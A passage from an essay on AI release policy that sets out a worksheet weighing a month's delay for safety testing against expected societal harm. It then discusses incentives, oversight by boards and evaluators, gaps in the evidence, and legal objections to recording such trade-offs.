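| Entry | Filled in |
|---|---|
| **Choice** | Release on October 1, or test until November 1 |
| **Limit fixed before testing** | Testers may get past the safeguards in at most 2 of 200 attempts |
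| **Test result** | 9 of 200 attempts |
| **Company's delay cost** | $200 million, of which a rival gains $150 million |
| **Society's delay cost** | $50 million that no rival gains + $60 million lost by users = $110 million |
| **Severe harm** | $50 billion; testing lowers the chance from 1% to 0.5% |
| **Scattered harm** | $10 for each of 10 million people; testing lowers the chance from 40% to 20% |
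| **Expected harm avoided** | $250 million + $20 million = $270 million |
| **Company's share of that** | 5%, or $13.5 million |
| **Lowest credible estimate** | Testing lowers the chance of severe harm by only 0.1 points, which avoids $70 million in all |
| **Who must make the case** | The head of product, for releasing on October 1 |
| **Rewards that depend on the date** | None for anyone who signs |
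| **Decision** | Test until November 1 |

The staff who estimate the harm should do so before they learn the launch date. By their central estimate, society gains $160 million from the delay, and by their lowest, it loses $40 million. The decision still requires judgment, but the sheet narrows the argument to whether a month of testing lowers the chance of severe harm by more than 0.18 percentage points, the break-even value once the scattered harm is counted.

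Waiting costs the company $200 million and saves it only $13.5 million. A company that cared only about its own money could fill in the sheet honestly and still release the model on October 1. The sheet can correct a misjudgment and show a board or an embedded evaluator how far the company's interest differs from the public's. But at such a company, it changes the outcome only if someone with the power to refuse the release acts on it.

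No company has published a trial of such a sheet. The evidence for it is indirect, since Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues did not test adding up scattered costs. A manager who wants to launch could also write down a low probability of harm, and the outcome of one release would not prove that estimate wrong. The company could check its staff's judgment sooner by also having them predict more common events, such as whether the company will have to withdraw an update within a month.

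Lawyers may object to putting any of this in writing, because mock jurors punished companies that had weighed safety against cost. A law requiring every developer to fill in the same sheet would keep the careful ones from standing out, but a jury could still see the figures.
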